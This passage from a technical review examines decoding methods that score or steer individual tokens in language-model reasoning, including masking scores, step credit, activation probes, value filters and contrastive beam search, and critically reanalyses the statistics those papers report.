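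Hiding one span at a time also misses information that appears twice. In the paper's example of a problem about buffet dishes, whose answer is 28, the line "36 − 10 + 2 = 28" received the lowest score. Khandoga and colleagues say this is because the subtraction is mechanical once the earlier numbers are known. A simpler explanation is that the next line repeats the 28, so the answer remains visible when the calculation is hidden.

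The score doesn't indicate whether a span is good or bad, because the answer *a* is whatever the model wrote, correct or not. Average scores were nearly the same in correct and incorrect solutions, and a high score in an incorrect solution may mark the step that led to the mistake. Longer spans also tended to score higher (correlation 0.56), so the method partly measures how much text it hides.

The paper uses "distractors" for the 3.5% of spans that made the answer more likely when hidden. These were less common in incorrect solutions (3.2% of spans) than in correct ones (4.9%). Because 76% of distractors came from incorrect solutions, the paper suggests that redundant reasoning is associated with failure, but incorrect solutions supplied 83% of all spans. Also, if hiding a span makes a wrong answer more likely, the span was probably helping.

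The scores are also puzzlingly large. Hiding the strongest distractor raised the answer's log-probability by 633. By the formula, the model must have given the answer a probability below e^−633 with that span visible, even though it had just written that answer. The published scores are probably on a different scale, so only comparisons between spans are safe to use. Khandoga and colleagues warn that the model's original training included no text with padding in the middle, so its behaviour may not show what would happen if the information were absent.

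### Suppressing a step in the weights

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoid editing the text at all. They argue that after an edit, the model can repair the damage as it continues, while any later steps left in place may still carry the deleted information. Their method changes the model's weights instead:

1. Stop the trace just before the step, make the model answer immediately, and record the average log-probability of that answer's tokens.
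2. Train a temporary version of the model to make the step less likely after this prefix, while penalizing changes to its predictions on another trace.
3. Give the new version the same prefix and measure the log-probability of the same answer again.

The step's interventional step credit is the size of the change:

c_n = | ℓ_original(a_n) − ℓ_changed(a_n) |

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token and a_n is the answer from the first stage. The prompt doesn't contain the text of the step at either measurement, so the score estimates whether the computation that would have produced the step also supports the answer the model would give at that point.

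The formula takes the absolute value, so a step gets the same credit for making the answer more likely as for making it less likely. The forced answer may also be wrong. In the base-16 problem, the model was heading for the answer 20 until one sentence proposed converting the number to decimal. Resampling showed the success rate rising sharply at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer didn't show the rise because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. Interventional step credit also starts from a forced answer, which could easily be wrong at such a turning point.

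The researchers tested their scores by deleting the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces. This preserved accuracy better than deleting the steps with the least attention or the lowest entropy (a measure of how uncertain the model was about its tokens), especially when they removed a large share of the trace. Suppressing high-scoring steps also changed the model's sampled answers more often than suppressing low-scoring ones. This partly follows from how the scores are defined, since a high score means that suppression changed the answer's probability. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar whether they suppressed high-scoring or low-scoring steps, so suppressing high-scoring steps doesn't seem to have harmed general performance more.

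This method is too slow to use while decoding, because each step needs its own training run of five updates. Li and colleagues also designed it for training. They scored 1,000 traces per model, labelled the top 40% of steps as important and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. They used the predictions in reinforcement learning to shorten a model's reasoning without discouraging the important steps.

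For a 7-billion-parameter model, average response length on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 6,557 to 2,491 tokens, while accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. Much of this improvement came from rewarding short correct answers, since an earlier method with the same kind of length penalty but no step credit reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens. The step credit therefore seems to have shortened responses without much effect on accuracy. A decoder could run the trained predictor during generation, but the predictor evaluates whole steps after the model has written them, so it wouldn't help to choose between candidate tokens.

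### Reading candidate value from activations

A probe is a small model that predicts something from another network's activations. Yang and colleagues used probes to predict relative candidate value, the measure that their RCTV dataset provides through resampling. They appended each candidate to its prefix, ran the network once and recorded the activations at the candidate's position. The probe then computes a weighted sum of k of these numbers:

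score = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_k z_k + b

The researchers chose the k activations that correlated most strongly with relative value, fitted the weights and tested the probe on problems it hadn't been trained on. They tried three kinds of activation in each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers: the output of the attention heads, the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, and the hidden state, which is the layer's full output.

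The main measure is pairwise AUC, which is 50% for a random ranking and 100% for a perfect one. It covers only the 729 pairs of candidates with a measured gap of at least 8 points, which should be the easiest to rank. The last column of the table shows how far the top-ranked candidate fell below the best measured one, on average over all prefixes.

| Basis for the ranking | Pairwise AUC | Average loss |
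|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 3.55 points |
| Log-probability | 50.9% | 3.46 points |
| Probability rank | 52.4% | 3.46 points |
| Probe on the token's embedding | 52.2% | 3.40 points |
| Probe on the hidden state, layer 20 | 56.6% | 3.39 points |
| Probe on the attention output, layer 11 | 56.8% | 3.35 points |
| Probe on the MLP output, layer 9 | 58.7% | 3.23 points |

A token's embedding is the fixed list of numbers that represents it in every context. A probe on the embedding scored only 52.2%, so the best probe must be using information beyond which token the candidate is. The model's own log-probability was almost useless for ranking these candidates, so a decoder can't rely on it alone at such positions.

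Two controls support the claim that the activations carry some signal. When the researchers shuffled the values among the candidates at each training prefix, the best probe's AUC fell to 49.9%. When they picked four activations at random instead of the four with the strongest correlations, the AUC was 50.1%. Both results are about chance, so the procedure doesn't create a signal where there is none.

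Still, an AUC of 58.7% is a weak signal. This AUC depends on the size of the score differences as well as their direction, so it isn't the share of pairs ranked correctly. Log-probability and probability, for example, order every pair identically, but their AUCs are 50.9% and 52.4%. If the probe's score differences roughly follow a bell curve, it ranks about 56% of these pairs correctly. Choosing its top candidate instead of a random one raised the chance of a correct answer by about 0.3 percentage points.

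The figure is also probably too high, because it is the best of 672 combinations of layer, activation type and k, all compared on the same data. The controls don't correct for this, because the researchers ran them only on four combinations that had already scored well. In a better test, Yang and colleagues kept the selected activations but refitted the weights on 500 less uncertain positions from the same traces. The 58.7% result did not carry over. The four activations behind it now scored between 47.6% and 51.7%, depending on how the probe combined them, while log-probability scored 54.9%. Two activations from layer 17 scored 57.3% to 60.5%, so some of the signal did carry over.

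Probes for two models with about 8 billion parameters each reached 62.0% and 62.3%, which were again the best results from many combinations. The researchers used different layers and numbers of activations for each model, so a developer would probably need to train a new probe for every model on a new set of resampled values.

Once trained, though, a probe takes very little compute to run. Reading the activations at a candidate's position takes one short pass per candidate. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that combines the activations at the end of the prefix with the vector the network uses to compute each candidate's logit. This version needs no extra pass, and its best result was slightly higher, at 59.2%.

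A probe finds a correlation, which doesn't show that the model uses those activations or that changing them would change the outcome. This limitation matters less for ranking candidates, because a sign of a good choice can be as informative as its cause. Acting on the score repeatedly is risky, however, because Yang and colleagues fitted their probes to prefixes the model wrote by ordinary sampling. A decoder that keeps choosing the highest-scoring candidate will gradually produce prefixes that ordinary sampling would seldom reach, and the correlation may not hold there.

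## Using influence to choose the next token

A decoder that has a score for every candidate token still needs a rule for turning the scores into a choice. The mildest rule adds a bonus to each candidate's logit. If I(t) is the score of candidate t and λ sets the strength of the steering, the new probabilities are

p′(t) = p(t) · exp(λ · I(t)) / Σ_j p(j) · exp(λ · I(j))

With λ = 0, the model's probabilities stay the same. A larger λ moves more probability to high-scoring tokens, but a token with a very low probability under the model needs a much higher score to overtake the others. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as the one that maximizes the average score minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the model's own probabilities, so λ sets how far the decoder may depart from the model in exchange for a better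 score. If the score covers only part of what follows, the exact bonus would also need a correction for the rewards of everything that may come later.

A filter instead drops every candidate whose influence score is below a threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same. The most forceful rule picks the candidate with the highest influence score and uses the model's probabilities only to draw up the list of candidates. Decoders usually apply this rule only at selected positions.

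### Influence can favour the wrong token

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the model always answers either 12 or 15. The table shows three candidates for the next token.

| Token | Probability | Chance of ending at 12 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 50% | 60% | 0.07 |
| But | 30% | 70% | 0.17 |
| Thus | 20% | 10% | 0.43 |

Without steering, the model reaches 12 with probability 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.53. A token's influence here is the absolute difference between 0.53 and the probability of reaching 12 after that token. Because there are only two possible answers, this equals the total variation distance between the distribution of answers after that token and the model's overall distribution of answers. "Thus" has by far the most influence because it leads to 15 with probability 0.9.

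If the decoder rewards influence with λ = 5, the weights of the three tokens become 0.5 · e^0.35 = 0.71, 0.3 · e^0.85 = 0.70 and 0.2 · e^2.15 = 1.72. Dividing each weight by their sum gives "Thus" a probability of 55%, and the chance of reaching 12 falls to 35%. The next table compares this rule with others for the same three tokens.

| Rule | So | But | Thus | Chance of 12 | KL divergence from the model |
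|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 30% | 20% | 53% | 0 |
| Most probable token | 100% | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.69 |
| Bonus for influence, λ = 5 | 23% | 22% | 55% | 35% | 0.31 |
| Bonus for candidate value, λ = 5 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 64% | 0.19 |
| Filter, candidate value at least 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 64% | 0.22 |
| Highest candidate value | 0 | 100% | 0 | 70% | 1.20 |

The size of a token's influence doesn't indicate whether the token helps. If "Thus" had led to 12 with a probability of 96% instead of 10%, its distance from 0.53 would have been the same. Attention weights, masking scores and distances between answer distributions all have this limitation. A decoder can use them to find where a choice matters, but it needs candidate value or another signed score to choose the token. Relative candidate value works just as well as candidate value in the bonus rule, because subtracting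 the same average from every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels.

### What noise does to the rules

The example assumes that the decoder knows each token's true value. In practice it has an estimate, and the rules respond differently to errors.

With a bonus, an error of η in one token's value multiplies its weight by exp(λη). Einbinder and colleagues show that if no value is off by more than η, the errors can shift the probabilities by a total variation distance of at most tanh(λη/2). For errors of up to 5 percentage points, this bound is 0.12 at λ = 5 and 0.85 at λ = 50. The larger λ is plausible for reasoning, since the best and worst candidates in the RCTV dataset differed by 7.3 points on average, and at λ = 5 a gap of that size improves the better token's odds against the worse one by only 44%. Raising λ increases the effect of such small differences,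 but it also amplifies the errors.

An error changes a filter's result only if it pushes a value across the threshold, so a filter is robust when most values lie far from the threshold, but not when they cluster around it. Candidates for the next step of a mathematics problem often have values within a few points of each other, so a fixed threshold would tend to keep or reject all of them. If the threshold fell among their values, noise would largely determine which candidates were kept.

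When a decoder picks the highest-scoring token, noise in the scores makes the gain look larger than it is, just as noise inflates the measured gaps in RCTV. If five candidates all have a true value of 50% and the decoder estimates each from 128 rollouts, the highest estimate will average about 55%. Choosing that token would appear to gain five points, even though all five candidates are equally good.

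Real differences between the candidates reduce this effect without removing it. Let the true values vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the noise still has a standard deviation of 4.4. If both follow bell curves, the share of the apparent advantage that is real is

2² / (2² + 4.4²) ≈ 17%

The top estimate would then be about 5.6 points above the candidates' average, but the chosen token's true value would be only about 1 point above it. Measuring the real gain therefore requires new rollouts, as it did for cliff tokens.

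### Testing a candidate-value probe during generation

Most positions offer no real choice, and a decoder can find the others by looking at the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

With natural logarithms, the entropy in the example is 1.03. If one token had a probability of 99% and another had 1%, it would be 0.06. An entropy gate lets the decoder intervene only when entropy is above a set threshold, which saves computation and leaves routine words alone. However, high entropy shows only that the model has several options. Two synonyms, for example, can split the probability evenly and lead to the same answers.

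Yang and colleagues combined an entropy gate with the top-scorer rule to test their probes for relative candidate value. They fitted a probe with four activations from layer 17 on 400 of the RCTV problems and tested it on the other 100. For each test problem, the model first wrote 4,000 tokens by ordinary sampling. Over the next 4,000 tokens, the decoder could intervene up to 64 times at high-entropy positions, each time writing the plausible candidate with the highest probe score. They then sampled 128 new continuations from the resulting prefix and counted the correct answers, so the gain doesn't depend on the probe's scores. They ran every problem twice and used the same random draws for all the rules.

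| Rule at the selected positions | Accuracy | Gain over ordinary sampling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.21% | – | – |
| Most probable candidate | 50.56% | 0.35 points | −3.47 to 4.18 |
| Random candidate, all equally likely | 51.84% | 1.63 points | −2.03 to 5.30 |
| Highest probe score | 54.51% | 4.30 points | 0.60 to 8.28 |

The gain of 4.30 points over ordinary sampling is probably real, but some of it could come from avoiding unlikely tokens rather than from the probe. Ordinary sampling could draw tokens with a probability below 1%, while the other rules never chose one at the selected positions. In the fairer comparison, with a random choice from the same candidates, the probe scored 2.67 points higher. The interval (−0.75 to 6.22) includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that the probe chose better than chance. The probe did beat always taking the most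 probable candidate, by 3.96 points (0.63 to 7.62).

The results for smaller numbers of interventions are mixed. With up to 8, the probe's accuracy was 50.8%, below that of the random choice (51.6%) and the most probable candidate (52.2%). With 16, it was level with the random choice, and with 32 it was 2.6 points ahead. With more interventions, the probe did better relative to random choice, as we would expect if it worked, but none of these differences from random choice was statistically clear. The test was also noisy, since ordinary sampling scored 47.0% in one run and 53.4% in the other. The probe-guided version did better than ordinary sampling in both runs and raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k continuations is correct.

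The researchers picked layer 17 after comparing probes on all 500 problems, including the 100 test problems. This possible flaw doesn't seem to matter much, because the gain over ordinary sampling was still 4.70 points (0.65 to 9.54) on the 61 test problems that had contributed nothing to the main measure in that comparison.

The 2.67-point gain is small compared with what the probes' offline results would suggest. On stored prefixes, the best probe's choice beat a random one by about 0.3 points at a single position. If that edge held at every intervention, 64 interventions would add almost 20 points. The offline edge may have been partly luck, the test used a different probe, and some traces may have offered fewer than 64 chances to intervene. The probe may also have become less accurate as the decoder moved away from the prefixes used to fit it.

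### A signal that predicts errors but doesn't fix them

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) came to a much more pessimistic conclusion about steering with activations. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of a complete reasoning trace, whether the answer was wrong. The probe's AUC was 95% for a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 new problems, and between 72% and 85% for the four others tested on new problems. They then tried to use the signal in four ways and concluded that it was "diagnostic, not causal".

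Removing the probe's error direction from the activations during generation raised accuracy by at most 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The strongest setting worked best for the larger model but lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 6 points. Asking the model to revise its answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and even revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by just 1 point.

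They also sampled 12 traces per problem and let the probe pick the one least likely to be wrong:

| Way of choosing from 12 traces | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random trace | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| A correct trace whenever there is one | 88% | 91% |

This result is important, but it has little to do with causation. A purely diagnostic signal would be enough to choose among finished traces, because the decoder only has to pick one that is probably right. The probe failed because it couldn't distinguish well between attempts at the same problem. An AUC of 95% across many problems doesn't require that ability, since a probe can score well by recognizing which problems are hard. In a separate check on problems with both correct and incorrect traces, the incorrect traces had higher error scores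 on average. They averaged 0.48, compared with 0.28 for correct traces, for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the averages were only 0.50 and 0.45 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

For the fourth test, Yuan and colleagues took hidden states from a correct trace and inserted them into a new attempt at the same problem. Blending the old and new states equally reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They treat this as the strongest evidence that the signal isn't causal. But hidden states carry information about the exact text at their position, so inserting states from a different text could ruin the output whether or not the error signal affects it. Subtracting only the error direction was less disruptive, and it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. That increase is consistent with going from 5 to 7 correct answers out of 15, so it is weak evidence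 either way.

The study therefore doesn't contradict the RCTV test. Yang and colleagues trained their probes on differences between candidates at the same prefix, which is the kind of comparison a decoder has to make. They also changed tokens instead of activations. Their target, candidate value, is causal because they measured it by forcing each token, but the probe only correlates with it.

### Letting a stronger model write a few tokens

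A second model can also show where to intervene. In Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, a small base model writes most of the text, and a larger reasoning model takes over for one token wherever the two disagree strongly. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy between their next-token distributions:

s = −Σ_i p_base(i) · log p_reasoning(i)

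The larger model takes over only if s exceeds a threshold set in advance using other problems and is also several times higher than its average over the preceding tokens. The second condition stops the decoder from switching back and forth in a difficult passage.

Cross-entropy measures the base model's uncertainty as well as the disagreement between the two models. It equals the base model's entropy plus the KL divergence between the models, so two identical models would still get a high score wherever both were uncertain. In the example with "So", "But" and "Thus", they would score 1.03. This partly explains why Shen and colleagues found that the positions with the highest cross-entropy overlapped strongly with those where the base model was most uncertain. They also tested the KL divergence alone, which is zero when the models are identical, and an entropy gate that finds the positions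 without the larger model.

The base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the reasoning model had 8 billion. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Who writes the text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 13.0% |
| Larger model writes 25% of tokens, at random positions | 26.4% |
| Larger model writes the first 25% of tokens | 25.7% |
| Larger model writes about 4%, where the models disagree | 29.1% |
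| Larger model writes about 13%, where the models disagree | 52.4% |
| Reasoning model of the same size as the base model | 43.4% |
| Larger reasoning model alone | 78.1% |

The gain is large, and the comparison with random positions shows that the choice of position matters. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the two models often agree at a random position, and letting the larger one write the token there changes nothing. Letting it write a random 25% of the tokens may therefore change fewer than 25%, whereas the disagreement gate picks exactly the positions where the larger model would write something else. The results show that the gate is good at finding tokens to change, but they don't show that each changed token has an unusually large effect.

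Shen and colleagues report that replacing 4% of the tokens recovered 91% of the gap to the reasoning model of the same size, as measured by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. In ordinary accuracy, it recovered about 53%. They also report that the method fixed 152 of 400 problems and broke only 3. The net change of 149 matches their pass@8 results at the 13% setting, so a problem apparently counted as correct if any of the eight attempts was right. On that measure, a problem that went from eight correct attempts to one would not have counted as broken. For a slightly larger base model, replacing about 6% of the tokens lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 75.4% to 72.0%.

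Disagreement shows that a better model would probably choose differently, but it isn't a causal measure, because nobody has forced each candidate and compared what follows. It is useful if a better model is available, but detecting it requires running the larger model at every step, and that model could have solved more of the problems by itself. Shen and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to study reasoning, not as an efficient decoder.

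### Choosing between "therefore" and "but"

In *Where Reasoning Breaks*, Park and Lei (2026) choose positions by the type of word, intervening at logical connectives such as "therefore", "however" and "but". These made up about 4 to 7% of the tokens but often had high entropy. To test how much connectives matter, they replaced one in each solution to a set of logic puzzles with a random connective and let the model continue. After the replacement, 41.1% of the correct solutions became wrong and 16.2% of the incorrect ones became correct.

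These are real interventions, but the difference between the two rates is little evidence about connectives. The model solved only about a third of the puzzles after the replacement. If it had started again with that success rate, it would have lost 67% of its correct answers and repaired 33% of the wrong ones, so the two rates would still have been far apart.

A second experiment had better controls. On another set of logic problems, substituting a random connective made 22.8% of correct solutions wrong, compared with 13.0% for substituting a random token at other uncertain positions. So connectives seem to be unusually sensitive. But replacing a connective with one of the same kind, such as "but" with "however", was almost as harmful, at 21.7%. If the logical relation mattered, near-synonyms should have done much less damage. Perhaps any unexpected word at these positions is enough to change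 how the model continues.

To choose a connective, Park and Lei's decoder looks ahead. It acts when the most probable token is a connective and at least one other connective is among the leading candidates. It then writes a short continuation after each one and measures the average entropy of the next-token distributions and the average log-probability of the tokens. After putting both measures on a common scale, it chooses the connective with

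lowest (standardized entropy − standardized log-probability)

With exactly two candidates, standardizing preserves which one each measure favours but discards by how much. If the two measures favour different candidates, the result is practically a tie.

This signal is causal because it comes from forcing each connective and observing what follows. But it measures the effect on the model's confidence, and a confident continuation can be wrong. On the two models with about 4 billion parameters, the method raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 1.5 and 0.9 points compared with greedy decoding. On a 12-billion-parameter model, it was slightly worse on all five. The largest model gained 22 points on one benchmark, but beam search gained 21 there, so greedy decoding had probably failed for a reason unrelated to connectives. On its other four benchmarks, the average fell by 1.2 points.

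Park and Lei also compare their work with self-consistency, which returns the most common of several sampled answers. For one model, they report an average of 65.7% for their methods, using about half the computation, and 65.2% for self-consistency. But the 65.7% uses the best of their three methods on each benchmark, chosen after seeing the results. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance, just as it can overstate a token's influence. The look-ahead method alone averaged 65.4%.

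### Limiting needless interventions

Even a helpful decoder will sometimes change text that would have turned out well. Einbinder and colleagues designed their filter to limit how often this happens. In their work, a token's value is the probability that the complete response will be safe if the model continues normally from that token. The decoder draws a token and keeps it if its value is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, it uses the token with the highest value among those it drew.

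With exact values, they prove that the filter never makes the expected result less safe. They also prove a limit on needless interventions. If a share p of the responses to a prompt would be safe without steering, the share of those safe responses in which the value ever falls below c is at most

c / (1 − c) · (1 − p) / p

The proof uses martingale theory, but a counting argument gives the same limit. Suppose 90 of 100 responses would end safely, and the filter intervenes when a response's chance of ending safely first falls below a threshold of 50%. Among the responses that fall below it, the unsafe ones should outnumber the safe ones. Only 10 responses are unsafe, so the filter would interfere with at most 10 of the 90 safe ones, or 11%. Lowering the threshold to 20% reduces the limit to 2.8%, but the filter then catches fewer unsafe responses.

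The limit would be much less useful for hard reasoning problems. If the model is right half the time and the threshold is 50%, the formula gives a limit of 100%, which rules out nothing. To keep needless interventions below about 11%, the threshold would have to be 10%, so the decoder would intervene only when a solution was already very unlikely to succeed.

The proof also requires the true values, while the decoder uses estimates from a small network that reads the model's hidden states. The researchers therefore set the threshold using a separate collection of safe responses, so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them. In their tests, the filter interfered at close to the chosen rate. This procedure requires new prompts to resemble those in the collection, but it doesn't require accurate estimates. Poor estimates would make the filter less effective, but they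 wouldn't make it interfere with safe responses more often.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the filter gave a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than three other steering methods, including two that aim for the bonus rule. It also stayed closer to the original responses. A single language model both labelled the value network's training responses and judged the final results, so the decoder may have learned some of that judge's mistakes.

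The true value, like candidate value, is a causal quantity, but the network's estimate reflects causal influence only to the extent that it is accurate. If the network mainly detects dangerous topics, it will give every candidate at a position nearly the same score, which will be little help in choosing between them.

### Separating the picture from the caption

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. A caption that already contains "knife" may continue with "fork" because the words usually occur together, even if the picture shows no fork. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called COAD that is meant to prevent this. COAD adjusts the probabilities at every token, unlike the designs that act at a few positions.

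COAD treats the text so far as set from outside, written do(text). Words that the model wrote itself are no independent evidence about the picture, so a separate object detector estimates which objects are present from the image alone. The researchers fine-tuned a second version of the model to use the detector's list. They then assumed that this version's predictions are a mixture of the original model's and those of an ideal model, and solved for the ideal one:

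P(y) = (1 + α) · P_tuned(y) − α · P_original(y)

Here y is the next token, and α depends on the assumed mixture. With α = 1, if the original model gives "fork" a probability of 30% and the tuned model gives it 20%, the result is 10%. If the tuned model instead gives it 10%, the result is −10%, which can't be a probability, so the mixture assumption can't hold exactly in every case. In practice, COAD is a form of contrastive decoding that favours tokens that the object list and the fine-tuning make more likely.

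Here, "causal" refers to how the method was derived. Tan and colleagues don't estimate each candidate's effect on later text. Both versions of the model still read the whole caption so far, so the tuned one can still infer a fork from the mention of a knife. Only the detector's list is unaffected by earlier words.

COAD still reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 29.6% to 5.3%, compared with 7.4% for the best competing method. The tuned model alone reached 10.8%, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning and the object list, and less came from the subtraction. COAD generated 10.5 tokens per second, less than half the original model's 24.4.

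On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, accuracy rose by at most one point. This fits the causal explanation, because the model has written almost nothing before it answers, so little of its own text can bias the answer. But a decoder that mentioned fewer objects would produce the same pattern, since the caption scores don't penalize leaving objects out.

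## Choosing tokens jointly with beam search and in diffusion models

A decoder that chooses tokens one at a time commits to each one before seeing what text will follow. Beam search delays that choice by keeping several partial texts, called beams, and comparing them after extending them. In the earlier example, greedy decoding chose "So" and missed the more probable pair starting with "Then" (0.27 against 0.15). With two beams, the decoder extends both openings and finds that pair. Adding beams makes the decoder less likely to discard a good opening, but no fixed number guarantees that it will keep one.

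An ordinary beam search scores a text by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Log-probabilities are never positive, so longer texts tend to score lower, and many versions use the average per token instead. The score can also include an influence term:

score(text) = log p(text) + λ · I(text)

With this term, the search can keep a beam that has a low probability if its influence score is high. It can also keep a beam with one poorly scoring token if the next few make up for it, which isn't possible when the decoder chooses each token separately. As with single tokens, the influence measure needs a sign, or the search will also favour texts that push the answer in the wrong direction.

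### Scoring a text under two prompts

*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind, Contrastive Beam Search. It adapts a training technique in which a model learns from the predictions it makes after seeing an expert's solution. A new question from a user comes with no expert solution, so the method uses two fixed sentences instead, neither of which appears in the answer. One is "This is an example for a response with excellent reasoning:", and the other replaces "excellent" with "wrong". The method adds each sentence to the question in turn and computes how likely the model would then be to write the same partial answer.

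Each token's reward is the difference between its two log-probabilities:

r(t) = log p(t | question, "excellent") − log p(t | question, "wrong")

A token with a probability of 40% after the first sentence and 20% after the second gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. A token that is equally likely after both gets zero. The reward R of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

This reward measures how a token depends on earlier text. The researchers intervene on one sentence in the prompt, hold everything else fixed, and observe that sentence's effect on a token, but not the token's effect on later text or on the answer. If the model used the two labels consistently, then by Bayes' rule R would measure how strongly the text indicates an excellent response rather than a wrong one. But a phrase can be typical of excellent solutions without making this solution more likely to be right.

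The rewards define a target distribution over complete answers:

p_target(text) ∝ p(text) · exp(λ · R(text))

This is the bonus rule for single tokens, applied to whole texts. Tan and colleagues tested λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.7. An answer that is twice as likely after "excellent" as after "wrong" has its weight multiplied by 1.19 at the lower strength and 1.62 at the higher one. Nobody can list all possible answers, so the method searches for good ones in blocks of 32 tokens:

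1. Start with 16 beams and extend each by up to 32 tokens, sampled from the model with the question alone at temperature 1.
2. Score each beam by the average, over all its tokens so far, of log p(t) + λ · r(t).
3. Move finished answers to a separate pool, remove duplicates and keep the four best unfinished beams.
4. Copy each of these four times to get back to 16 beams, and repeat for up to 96 rounds.
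5. Return the finished answer with the highest score.

The copies diverge again in the next round because the model samples their continuations separately.

### Why reweighting each token separately goes wrong

A simpler decoder would skip the search, multiply each candidate's probability by exp(λ · r) and draw the next token. But this samples from a different distribution. To get a candidate's correct probability, we have to add up the weights of all the complete texts that begin with it. Each of those weights contains the factor p(t) · exp(λ · r(t)) for the candidate itself, so we can take that factor out of the sum:

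p_target(t) ∝ p(t) · exp(λ · r(t)) · ζ(t)

ζ(t) = Σ_c p(c | t) · exp(λ · R(c))

Here c runs over all possible continuations after t. The factor ζ(t) is the future correction, the average of exp(λ · R) over those continuations. The simpler decoder treats ζ as 1 for every candidate, which is guaranteed to be correct only at the last token, because nothing follows it.

An invented case with two-word texts shows the difference. The first word is "So" or "Then", each with a probability of 50%. At λ = 1, the reward multiplies the weight of "So" by 1.25 and that of "Then" by 0.8. The second word is "we" or "it", also with a probability of 50% each. After "So", the reward leaves both weights unchanged. After "Then", the reward multiplies the weight of "we" by 4 and that of "it" by 0.25. The future correction is therefore 1 for "So" and 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 2.125 for "Then".

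| Text | Model's probability | Total multiplier | Target distribution | Reweighting each token separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So we | 25% | 1.25 | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| So it | 25% | 1.25 | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Then we | 25% | 3.2 | 54.2% | 36.7% |
| Then it | 25% | 0.2 | 3.4% | 2.3% |

The target distribution starts with "Then" 58% of the time, but the simpler decoder does so only 39% of the time because it applies a small penalty to that word without accounting for the large reward that may follow. The average log-reward after "Then" is zero, since the gain from "we" and the loss from "it" are equal in size on the log scale. The correction is still more than 2 because a few very good continuations outweigh many poor ones once the rewards are exponentiated.

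Each reward measures upstream dependence, but the future correction is a downstream effect, so exact sampling would require looking ahead. Rollouts could estimate this correction, as Tan and colleagues point out, but they would require the same heavy computation that resampling does elsewhere.

Power sampling, one of the methods Tan and colleagues compare with their own, addresses the same problem without extra prompts. It aims to sample complete texts in proportion to their probability raised to a power, here the fourth. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 also uses the fourth power, but applies it to each token separately. In the example where "So" and "Then" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the low temperature makes "So" 7.7 times as likely as "Then" at the first position, but under the power distribution the best pair starting with "Then" is 10.5 times as likely as the best pair starting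 with "So". Tan and colleagues treat power sampling as the special case of their method in which the reward is the model's own log-probability.

### How close the search comes to its target

Contrastive Beam Search takes account of the rewards within each block, but it still sets the future correction to 1 for everything after the block. Tan and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If no token's reward is larger than r_max in either direction, the total variation distance between the truncated and the correct distribution at one step is at most

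tanh(λ · r_max · (T − t − K))

where T is the full length, t the current position and K the block size. The error must shrink as the text nears its end. Added up over a whole answer, the limit is about K times lower than for reweighting each token separately.

However, the limit is of little use for answers of realistic length. Suppose λ is 0.25 and r_max is 0.1, so no token's probability differs by more than about 10% between the two prompts. For the maximum length of 3,072 tokens, the limit at the first block is indistinguishable from 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions. It falls to 0.66 only when 32 tokens remain after the current block. A tighter version, which assumes that the rewards average zero under the model's own probabilities, gives 0.44 at the first block with the same numbers, but practically 1 if r_max is 0.5.

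The proof also describes a sampler, while the method keeps the four highest-scoring beams and returns the best answer. The score counts the model's probability twice, because likely blocks are already sampled more often and then score higher for being likely. To sample from the target, the method should select beams according to their rewards alone. The theory explains why to score blocks instead of single tokens, but it doesn't show that the answers follow the target distribution.

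In a test with the smallest model, accuracy peaked with blocks of 32 tokens and declined with longer ones, although in theory longer blocks should always reduce the error. Tan and colleagues attribute the peak to long blocks leaving few opportunities to drop a poor beam and 16-token blocks containing too little text to score reliably.

### Results for Contrastive Beam Search

The researchers tested four models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500. "Beam search" is the same block-by-block procedure with λ = 0, and "power sampling" is the better of the two versions they ran.

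| Model | Low temperature | Beam search | Power sampling | Contrastive, λ = 0.25 | Contrastive, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 34.2 | 39.8 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 43.6 |
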